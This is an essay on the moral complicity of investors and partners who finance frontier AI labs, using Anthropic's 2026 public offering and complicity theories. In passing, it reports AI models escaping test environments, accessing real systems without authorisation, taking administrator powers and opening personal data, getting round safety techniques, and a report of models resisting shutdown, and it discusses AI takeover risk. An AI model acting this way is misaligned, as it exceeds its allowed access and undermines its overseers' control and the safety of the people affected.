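# Moral complicity of investors and partners who finance risky AI development

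## Who pays for frontier AI and what complicity means

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A lab trains a model on vast quantities of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips, and then sells access to it. Sales have rarely covered the cost, so most labs depend on outside money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). xAI, Elon Musk's lab, raised $20 billion in a single round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026). Google DeepMind has less need of such rounds because Google owns it and funds it from its own profits.

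Leaders of these companies also say that the work could end in catastrophe. Catastrophic risk means a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. If a lab does wrong by running such a risk, the people who make its work possible may share the responsibility. Philosophers and lawyers call this complicity, and critics have long accused those who finance arms makers, tobacco companies and coal mines of it. AI differs in that the worst harm has not happened and may never happen, and many of the warnings come from inside the companies. A frontier lab's backers are those who supply it with money, chips, computing services or revenue.

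### What a backer could know

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and accessed real computer systems without authorisation (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two were "gambling with our lives". He told the US broadcaster NPR that AI systems were improving very fast while nobody yet knew how to control them safely (WYSO, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

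Four days later Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help substantially in building the next generation of AI, a process that could outrun human understanding. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without supervision) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. He wrote that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that such a swarm might take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every lab with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting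 the evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He also postponed OpenAI's initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the general public) until at least 2027. Mint's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) quotes him calling it unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade". He did not say how large he thought the chance was.

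A sceptical investor has some reason to discount all this. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* reports that President Trump called the talk of danger to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, and that Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, thought the labs were courting investors by presenting themselves as the safe choice. Altman's delay is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it appears. The *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027, largely because SpaceX's shares had tumbled soon after their own listing (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as salesmanship, since he was leaving the company whose shares it might have promoted.

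A better reply for a backer is to believe everything the lab leaders say. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A backer who relies on Amodei's view of the danger can fairly rely on his view of the remedy too, although he has an obvious interest in continuing development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observed that Amodei has to hold this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

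So backers know that well-placed people see a serious chance of catastrophe and disagree about whether the labs can manage it. This falls short of knowing that a wrong is under way, but anyone who put in money after September 2026 can't claim that nobody gave any warning. Earlier backers need separate treatment, though public calls for a pause go back at least to 2023.

### Seven kinds of backer

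Backers differ in what they provide and what they get to decide. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual contracts vary.

| Backer | What it supplies | Does the lab receive new money? | What say it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early investors | Cash while the company is young and has few other sources | Yes | Sometimes a board seat, vetoes or a right to information, if they bargain for them |
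| Strategic investors (companies that invest partly to sell to the lab, buy from it or use its technology) | Cash, sometimes partly as computing credit, alongside a commercial contract | Yes | Whatever the deal grants, such as consultation rights or a seat at board meetings |
| Chip makers | Processors | No, the lab or its cloud provider pays them, unless they also invest | No vote; some influence through the allocation and terms of sale of scarce chips |
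| Cloud providers | Computing services from their data centres | No, the lab pays them, unless they also invest | No vote; contract terms, sometimes with a power to suspend service |
| Business customers | Revenue | Yes, as income from sales | No vote; contract terms and the freedom to leave |
| Buyers of listed shares | The price of the shares | Yes if they buy new shares from the company, no if they buy from another holder | Usually votes, though some companies issue shares with few votes or none |
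| Index funds | The savings of many people, spread across every company in a market index | Mostly no | Large blocks of votes, which the fund manager usually casts |

One company can appear in several of these rows. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI and has also sold it computing services. "Backer" is a slightly loose term at the bottom of the table, where a fund may hold a lab's shares without having given the lab any money. Such funds still belong in the discussion because they own part of the company and can often vote.

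Investors' influence over a lab does not depend only on how much they invest, and some labs deliberately limit it. OpenAI divides control between a non-profit and a for-profit body, and Altman told *Fortune* that the company needs to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". An investor in such a company has less power to push it either to be more careful or to move faster. Whether this reduces the investor's responsibility is debatable, because someone who funds a dangerous activity without any say in it chose to accept those terms.

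### New money and old shares

Whether a share purchase finances a company depends on who sells the share. Suppose a lab issues 10 million new shares at $50 each on the primary market. It receives $500 million, less the banks' fees, and can spend the money on chips. A month later Maria, who bought 1,000 of the new shares, sells them to Jonas at $60 each. Maria receives $60,000 and the lab receives nothing, because this sale takes place on the secondary market, where investors buy shares from each other. Nearly all everyday share trading happens there.

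In a public offering, early investors may sell some of their holdings alongside the company's new shares. For the company, the offering is chiefly a way to raise money. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff that an offering is "a milestone, another fundraise", according to Financial Express.

Jonas is indirectly connected to the lab's finances. If many buyers like him keep the share price at $60 instead of $50, the lab will raise $600 million instead of $500 million from its next 10 million shares, and the shares it gives its staff will be worth more. Jonas alone has almost no effect on the price. Norway's oil fund and the market's reaction to the September calls provide some evidence of how far large holders can move it.

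### Limited liability

Shareholders can lose their whole investment but do not owe the company's debts or damages. This rule, limited liability, lets strangers pool money without risking their homes on one another's conduct, and large companies could hardly raise money from the public without it. Because it caps shareholders' losses, it also changes which risks are worth taking for them.

Suppose Maria holds $10,000 of shares in a company worth $50 billion. Its managers are considering a plan with a 90% chance of doubling the company's value and a 10% chance of causing $550 billion of damage and ruining it. Maria would gain or lose $10,000, so her expected gain is 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $10,000 = $8,000, and she should welcome the plan. If it fails, the company can pay the victims $50 billion, and they bear the other $500 billion. The plan is a good bet for Maria only because other people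 bear most of the loss. She owns one five-millionth of the company, and if she owed that fraction of the shortfall, failure would cost her a further $100,000 and her expected result would be 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $110,000 = −$2,000.

Damage on that scale is plausible if Amodei is right that an AI takeover of the internet could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He also wants the law to keep AI companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and Mowshowitz quotes that passage with approval. But a company can't pay more in damages than its assets are worth. If humanity went extinct, liability would compensate no one, because Maria and everyone else would be dead and there would be no courts.

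Limited liability caps what shareholders owe as shareholders. It does not protect a person who takes part in a wrong directly, and US courts have had to decide when a supplier's help counts as taking part. It also does not settle whether investors and partners are morally complicit, since people can bear blame for things that no court would make them pay for.

### Lending a car to a reckless driver

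Complicity means being responsible for someone else's wrong because one contributed to it or took part in it. Suppose Anna lends her car to Ben, knowing that he drives through town at twice the speed limit. He does so again and injures a cyclist. Ben is the principal, the party that commits the wrong. Anna wasn't driving and didn't want anyone hurt, but most people would say that she shares the blame.

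If Ben stole the keys, she contributed nothing by choice. If she had no reason to doubt his driving, she made an innocent mistake. If she had heard the stories and took care not to ask, she is at fault for not knowing. These variations match the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's threshold for complicity, as *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* summarises it: the contribution must be voluntary, and the contributor must know, or be at fault for not knowing, that she is contributing and what she is contributing to. She need not share the principal's purpose.

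Anna might protest that a neighbour would have lent Ben a car anyway. Investors often make the same argument, known as replaceability. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper on the ethics of drug services, repeats an example in which a man sells a gun to a murderer who could easily have bought one elsewhere. The seller is still complicit because he provided the gun. Many people agree about the gun but are less sure about buying a thousand ordinary shares. Philosophers' theories of complicity differ on this point, which also arises with Anthropic's public offering.

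Being complicit in a wrong differs from committing it jointly. If Anna and Ben agree to race two cars through the town, both are principals, since each commits the wrong. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and causality* that principals and accomplices both contribute causally, but in different ways. Anna's loan affects the cyclist only through Ben's decisions, just as a backer's money affects the world only through the lab's decisions. An investor who planned a reckless project with a lab would be closer to a principal.

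Someone can also benefit from a wrong without having contributed to it. Ben's sister gets a parcel an hour early because he sped, though she did not ask him to hurry and knew nothing about it. Perhaps she owes the cyclist something if she learns what happened, but only because she benefited. Mellema (2016) argues in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* that a person must perform a contributing action to be an accomplice. On that view Jonas, who bought old shares from Maria, may look more like the sister than like Anna, at least until he votes. An early investor who sells at a large profit has both contributed and benefited.

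A passer-by who sees Ben reaching for the keys and could easily take them from him has a different kind of duty. She has done nothing wrong and gained nothing, but she has a responsibility to help prevent future harm, which grows with her ability to prevent it. A pension fund that owns no AI shares but can influence ministers could have such a duty, and so could a customer that a lab depends on. Anna has this duty too, so even after lending Ben the car, she should phone him and tell him to bring it back.

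Suppose Ben gets home and hits nobody. He has still put other people in danger without asking them, and most of us would count that as a wrong, with Anna complicit in it. This version is closest to AI, where the charge is that labs expose everyone to a risk. The best defence of labs and their backers is that imposing a risk can be justified. Most of us wouldn't blame a man for lending his car to a driver rushing a patient to hospital, provided the danger to others was small enough, and Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also argues that Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful, so that the overall risk is lower than it would be without the company. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's racing induces its rivals to race as well. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls the contest for market share and investors' cash "a recipe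 for the worst possible outcomes". If Amodei is right, there may be no wrong for his company's backers to be complicit in, however much they knew.

### Three questions for every backer

If a lab is doing wrong, its backers are complicit to different degrees. Each backer's complicity depends on what it knew or would have known if it had looked, what its contribution added given who else was ready to supply the same thing, and what it could have changed through votes, contract terms, public pressure or refusal.

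The answers may support different conclusions. An office worker whose pension sits in an index fund adds almost nothing to an AI company's finances, has no vote of her own and may not know that she owns part of it. An early investor may have supplied money when few others would and the danger was easier to dismiss, and could have asked for a board seat in return. A chip maker knows the industry well, but it can argue that its customers would turn to a competitor. The strength of that argument depends on how scarce the chips are. People who bought Anthropic's shares at its public offering in November 2026 had heard the chief executive's warning two months earlier. If they bought newly issued shares, their money went to the company.

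## Buying into Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes its business and risks to potential investors, on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its shares began trading. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. The offering is therefore a good test of how far a warning makes an investor responsible for what follows.

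### The warnings

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company acknowledged that its own people share this concern. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with hidden faults could therefore damage the work meant to catch them. Anthropic also admitted that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that it might become worse at measuring whether they behave as intended.

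Disclosures that summer showed that some of this had already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, four models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator powers, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

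Anthropic also warned that an AI catastrophe could cause losses too large for any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, to cover (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reproduces the passage).

There are reasons to think that Anthropic's filing understates the danger of its AI, although an investor might dismiss the warnings it does contain as routine. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly because shareholders sue over the ones they leave out, and Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Mowshowitz complained on his blog thezvi that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most safety problems as routine, making Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. Outside the filing, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys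 humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan reports. Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info* reports that Hubinger has estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within ten years. It also reports, from a draft of the prospectus, that safety work received about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July.

### The sale

On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026), citing the company's press release, reports that Anthropic sold 956,351,354 new shares and existing holders sold another 23,648,646. At $83 a share, Anthropic received about $79.4 billion before fees and the existing holders about $2 billion, so about 98% of the money buyers paid went to Anthropic. The existing holders who sold were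 the company's seven founders, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares directly to a group of companies in a private placement. They paid the same price as the public, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). The buyers named in news reports are chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom. Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed*. With the extra shares that the banks sold to meet demand, Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in total, the most any company has raised by going public.

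Investors wanted many more shares than were on sale. Hughes, in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*, cites a person familiar with the sale who put orders at well over $500 billion from institutions and $115 billion to $120 billion from individuals. More than half of the institutions that bid got no shares. The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. It fell as much as 15% the next day.

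The public offering made a much larger expansion easier for Anthropic to afford, but it did not rescue the company. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it, as Mowshowitz points out. It had also promised to spend $895.4 billion in the years ahead, mostly on computing, according to the Swedish report *AI-jättens börsnotering övertecknad sex gånger* (Dagens PS, 2026).

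### Three theories of complicity

Suppose Elena buys 12 shares in the offering for $996, and suppose for now that Anthropic does wrong by developing AI as fast as it does. Is she complicit in that wrong?

Gardner's answer depends on whether Elena made a difference. In *Complicity and causality* he argues that nobody can take part in a wrong without contributing to it causally. Elena's money does reach Anthropic, which can spend it on training models. But the banks had orders for several times the shares on offer, so if she had stayed out, somebody else would have paid the $996. Early funders of AI labs have less reason to say they were replaceable. Another of Gardner's arguments goes against Elena. He thinks that everyone has reason to care about wrongs, whoever commits them, and that failing to prevent one can in principle make a person an accomplice. We usually blame helpers more than bystanders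 because it is easier to refuse to help than to stop somebody else. Elena can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but she could have refused to buy and lost only the chance of a profit.

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher who debated the subject with Gardner, denies that an accomplice has to make a difference. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that removing any one of them would not have prevented the firestorm. Kutz thinks the crews still share responsibility for the destruction, because each intentionally did its part in the raid. He calls this intention to do one's part a "participatory intention."

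His theory fits some buyers better than others. A man who buys shares to help Anthropic build powerful AI before its rivals do is doing his part in a common project, even if his $996 makes no noticeable difference to the total. Elena may see her purchase as a bet on a price. She has no role in any plan, gets no instructions and would be surprised to hear that she was helping to build anything, so the comparison with the crews fits her poorly. In *Complicity* (2017), Bazargan-Forward takes a position between Gardner's and Kutz's, holding that causation can account for the standard cases but not for all genuine complicity.

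Lepora and Goodin, whose threshold for complicity I described with Anna and Ben's car, allow for degrees.

 They ask how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the helper was for helping, how much the help contributed, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives the formula:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity. BF, the badness factor, is how bad the wrong itself is. RF, the responsibility factor, covers the threshold conditions of voluntariness and knowledge. CF, the contribution factor, covers how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong, whether the helper could reverse it, when it was given, and what part the helper had in the planning. SP is shared purpose. RF multiplies both halves of the formula, so if it is zero there is no blame. For example, a bank teller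 who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery but bears no blame.

### Scoring three buyers

Lepora and Goodin don't say how to measure these factors, so the numbers below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are only illustrations. BF is 1 throughout, on the assumption that Anthropic is doing a serious wrong. The simplest measure of contribution is the buyer's share of the $119.5 billion that the sale raised.

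| Buyer | RF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip company that puts $10 billion into the private placement | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Elena, who buys 12 shares in the offering | 0.6 | 0.000000008 | 0 | 0.000000005 |
| An index fund that later buys $500 million of shares from other holders | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chip company bears the most responsibility because it knows the industry and its staff can judge the warnings. It also shares some of Anthropic's purpose, since it sells more chips if Anthropic trains bigger models. Elena read the warnings but is less able to tell which to believe. An index fund buys whatever the index contains, though its managers chose that rule and could have read the prospectus.

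Counting the index fund's contribution to Anthropic as zero slightly understates it. A week before trading began, Dagens PS reported that index funds might have to buy about $19 billion of the shares soon after the listing. Investors who expected those purchases had a reason to bid more in the offering, so the funds may have helped Anthropic before they bought anything. The section on Norway's oil fund covers the evidence on how far such buying moves prices.

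Elena's score shows a problem with the formula. If she bought the same 12 shares because she wanted Anthropic to win the race, her shared purpose would rise from 0 to 0.1 and her blame to 0.06, about 12 million times what it was and more than a third of the chip company's. Nearly all of that blame would come from her attitude. That half of the formula also leaves out how bad the wrong is, so supporting a small wrong would add as much blame as supporting a catastrophe. The formula is safer to use as a list of things to consider than as a way of calculating blame.

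### Whether Anthropic is doing wrong

All these scores apply only if there is a wrong, which Anthropic's founders would deny. In their letter to prospective shareholders, they wrote that they had founded the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. According to Mint, Anthropic presents the offering itself as a step towards reducing the risk.

We let people expose strangers to danger without asking them. Airlines, for example, fly over houses, though a crash could kill a family inside. We accept this because the chance is tiny, the family can fly too, and insurers pay if a plane comes down. AI could bring larger benefits than air travel, but it falls short on risk and insurance. A 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can insure against a catastrophe.

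The founders' better argument is that other companies would build dangerous AI anyway. Gardner discusses a case with a similar structure, in which kidnappers tell a captive that they will torture a hundred people unless he tortures one innocent person to death. If he can be justified in doing the lesser harm, perhaps a lab can be justified in adding some risk of its own to reduce the total. But the captive knows that the kidnappers aren't bluffing and how many people will suffer, whereas Anthropic doesn't know how reckless its rivals would be without it or how much faster they move because of it.

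Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is for AI as a whole. To judge Anthropic, we would need to know how the risk would change if the company didn't exist. If the chance of extinction is 15% without Anthropic and 14% with it, the company saves 80 million lives in expectation, and its investors deserve thanks. If the chance with Anthropic is 16%, the company causes 80 million deaths in expectation. Nobody can detect a one-point difference in either direction, because Amodei's range is fifteen points wide.

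When the facts are this uncertain, I expect the person creating a danger to justify it, instead of leaving everyone else to show that it is unjustified.

 

According to Mills, Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best models and that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI. But Anthropic has also called for limits on the pace of development and agreed to let in outside evaluators, two steps a reckless company probably would not have taken.

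Anthropic might also say that competition leaves it no choice. Even if that excused the company, it would not excuse Elena. For Lepora and Goodin, an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, not on how much the wrongdoer is to blame. In their example, copied out in georgia15's reading notes, *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim does. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. Anthropic's rivals may put pressure on it, but nobody pressured Elena to buy shares.

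A buyer could accept that Anthropic does some wrong and still defend the purchase as the lesser evil, by arguing that money for Anthropic strengthens a more careful lab against less careful ones. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) allows for this kind of defence. Lepora and Goodin developed their theory with humanitarian workers in mind, who sometimes have to supply a warlord to reach starving people. They hold that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good, though they insist that it remains a wrong. That condition is hard for an investor to meet, since Elena, for example, could have given her $996 to an organisation that works on AI safety.

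### A harm that may never happen

If AI turns out well and nobody is hurt, Elena will be like Anna on the night when Ben gets home without hitting anyone. That would be a great relief, but it wouldn't change what she did in November 2026 or what she knew at the time.

Blomberg gives the example of a man who pulls a trigger knowing that his victim has a 0.8 probability of dying. The 0.2 chance of survival doesn't make him innocent. Blomberg also argues that whether a killer uses a gun or another person who chooses freely makes no difference in itself to his blame. If he is right, Elena can't escape blame merely because the harm would come through the choices of Anthropic's managers. But unlike the killer, Elena wants nobody dead, and the probability of a death is much lower, so the case against her is one of recklessness.

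Low probabilities can still matter when the stakes are this high. If the $119.5 billion increased the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, that would mean 8 million expected deaths. Elena provided about one part in 120 million of the money, so her share would be about 0.07 of a death. That is like accepting a one in fifteen chance of killing somebody in the hope of a return on $996, which almost nobody would knowingly do.

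She can reply that her purchase changed nothing because somebody else would have bought the shares, in which case the right figure is close to zero. Or she can reply that Anthropic lowers the risk. If the offering reduced the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the same arithmetic gives her credit for 0.07 of a life. But the calculation does rule out the claim that $996 is too little to matter whatever Anthropic does with it. Her tiny contribution looked harmless in the table because a scale from 0 to 1 can't represent 8 billion deaths very well.

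### Wanting only a return

Most buyers wanted to make money, and presumably hardly any wanted a catastrophe. Lepora and Goodin don't regard this as a defence, because they think someone can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, though sharing it adds to the blame. Gardner's theory gives the same result, because money has the same effects whatever the buyer hopes for.

Under Kutz's theory, which rests on intention, an investor may be complicit even if she doesn't want the harm that results. The relevant intention is participatory, meaning an intention to do one's part. A navigator on the way to Dresden may have wanted only to get home alive, but he still meant to guide the aircraft to its target.

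How closely Elena resembles the navigator depends on how she expects to profit. If she plans to hold her shares for ten years, she is counting on Anthropic to build better models than its rivals, so she wants the company to do what creates the danger. But she would be just as happy if it could do so safely, so she doesn't want the risk itself. If she sold at the close on the first day, she made $14.17 a share because other people were eager to buy, and Anthropic's technology had little to do with her gain. She then looks less like a participant than the long-term holder does. But her $996 had already gone to Anthropic and the founders, and it stayed with them after she sold.

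### What philosophers say about shareholders in general

Philosophers were debating whether it is wrong to invest in objectionable companies long before AI. William Irvine's 1987 article *The Ethics of Investing* rejects the simple rule that it is wrong to invest in a company that does wrong, in favour of a narrower rule that it is wrong to do something that enables others to do wrong. Robert Larmer defended the simple rule in a reply ten years later.

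If Anthropic does wrong, then under the simple rule Elena, the chip company and the index fund all act wrongly, because they hold its shares. Irvine's rule applies most clearly to the chip company, whose $10 billion went straight to Anthropic. It applies weakly to Elena and hardly at all to the fund, which paid other shareholders. The simple rule oddly forbids buying even one share in order to attend the annual meeting and object. Irvine's rule allows that, but it also allows people to profit from companies they think are doing wrong, as long as they buy their shares from other shareholders.

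In his 2008 thesis on the ethics of investing, Joakim Sandberg considered the more practical question of whether an investor's choices make any difference. He doubted that avoiding the shares of objectionable companies achieves much. This suggests that Elena might do more good with her time than by refusing to invest. For example, she could write to her representative about AI laws whether or not she owns 12 shares.

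### Private gains and uninsured losses

Another objection to owning the shares applies to every holder, including the index fund. As in Maria's bet, shareholders keep the profits if Anthropic succeeds, while the public bears most of the damage if it causes a disaster. Chakravorti (2026) makes a related complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else.

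Limited liability explains part of this, and the lack of insurance adds to it. If an insurer judged that Anthropic had a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year. That would be a large expense for Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss of $1.3 billion, according to Dagens PS. Since nobody sells such a policy, the public bears the risk without being paid for it, and Anthropic's shares are worth more than they would be if the company had to pay the premium.

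Shareholders benefit from the missing premium every year, including the years in which nothing goes wrong. The index fund gains as much as anyone, though it contributed nothing to the risk. Gardner thinks multinational companies that profit from cheap infrastructure built by slaves may be doing wrong by compounding someone else's wrong, though he warns that calling this complicity can be misleading. If Anthropic is doing wrong, the index fund's position is similar but much less serious.

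Shareholders don't keep all of the gains from AI. If AI helps to cure a disease, patients will benefit far more than Anthropic can charge them. The public bears risks without compensation, but it also receives benefits it doesn't pay for, which Amodei thinks are enormous. However, shareholders chose to invest after 93 pages of warnings, while the public had no say in whether to accept the risks.

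Anthropic's share price may make the company more careful about ordinary accidents, since lawsuits and new regulations would cost shareholders money. It can't do the same for extinction, because an investor who thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will die has no financial reason to pay less for the shares. Money will be useless to him if that happens. Mowshowitz jokes that Anthropic's bonds would perform exactly as well as its shares if AI killed everyone. The jump to $111.50 on the first morning is therefore no evidence that buyers thought the danger was small, since they could have believed everything in the prospectus and paid the same price.

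## Early funders who feared AI

Several people funded AI labs in their early years because they thought AI might destroy humanity and hoped their money would give them a say in how the labs behaved. They knew the arguments about catastrophic risk long before any prospectus listed them. Others who had the same fear chose not to fund the labs.

### Two funders and a refusal

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. The foundation gives away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In return for the grant, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It thought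 that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups working only on reducing risk.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, invested in DeepMind before Google bought it and ended up with about 1% of the company. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had doubts about Anthropic even then, because a new lab focused on safety was also another competitor in the race. By April 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". He said Anthropic was far more careful than the other labs he had seen, but he was not sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

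Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written about the dangers of AI for years, was invited to invest in the same Anthropic round, which he says valued the company at $1 billion. He declined to avoid adding to the risk. He didn't want to signal that founding another lab was a good idea or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough, and he thought Anthropic was inviting people like him partly to gain such an endorsement. The evidence for his motive is his own account, which he first gave publicly in 2023, two years after the round.

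### The argument for buying influence

Tallinn and Open Philanthropy never set out their reasoning in quite this form, but both relied on something like it:

1. The lab will find the money anyway, so the investor's cheque hardly speeds up AI.
2. The cheque buys a say in the lab, through a board seat, votes or information, which an indifferent investor would not use to promote safety.
3. The investor will learn about dangerous decisions in time and have enough power to change them.
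4. The resulting gain in safety outweighs any harm that the investment does in other ways, such as making the lab look respectable.
5. Therefore investing makes a catastrophe less likely than declining does.

The second premise held for large funders, at least at first. After Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, Karnofsky was one of the four directors OpenAI listed. Tallinn could have had a seat on Anthropic's board but preferred to argue for Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee he trusted to represent his worries. Wei Dai would have had no vote, because the small investors' money was to go through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold their shares, and its manager would have cast the votes. Anthropic explained that start-ups commonly do this. Wei Dai accepted that but pointed out that some companies let such investors vote for themselves.

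Even funders with a large say in an AI company can lose that influence. Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board until Google bought the company in 2014. Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI and wanted control of the for-profit company that its founders were planning, but the other founders refused (KIOS, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). He later sued, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

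The third premise held up worse. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. She later said in an interview that the directors learned on Twitter about ChatGPT's release in November 2022 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes more than once (*Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about it (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Altman told the same court that he was honest and trustworthy.

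The board seat was a poor source of information, since its holder was not told about the company's biggest launch. But the board still had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Toner testified that the reason was a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Mira Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, feared that the company would fall apart. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

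A director who wants to slow a lab down will usually face staff and investors who stand to lose a great deal if she succeeds. Defenders of the 2017 grant can say, perhaps rightly, that the board seat was worth having and that the directors used their power badly. But the argument for buying influence has to hold up even when staff and investors oppose the director.

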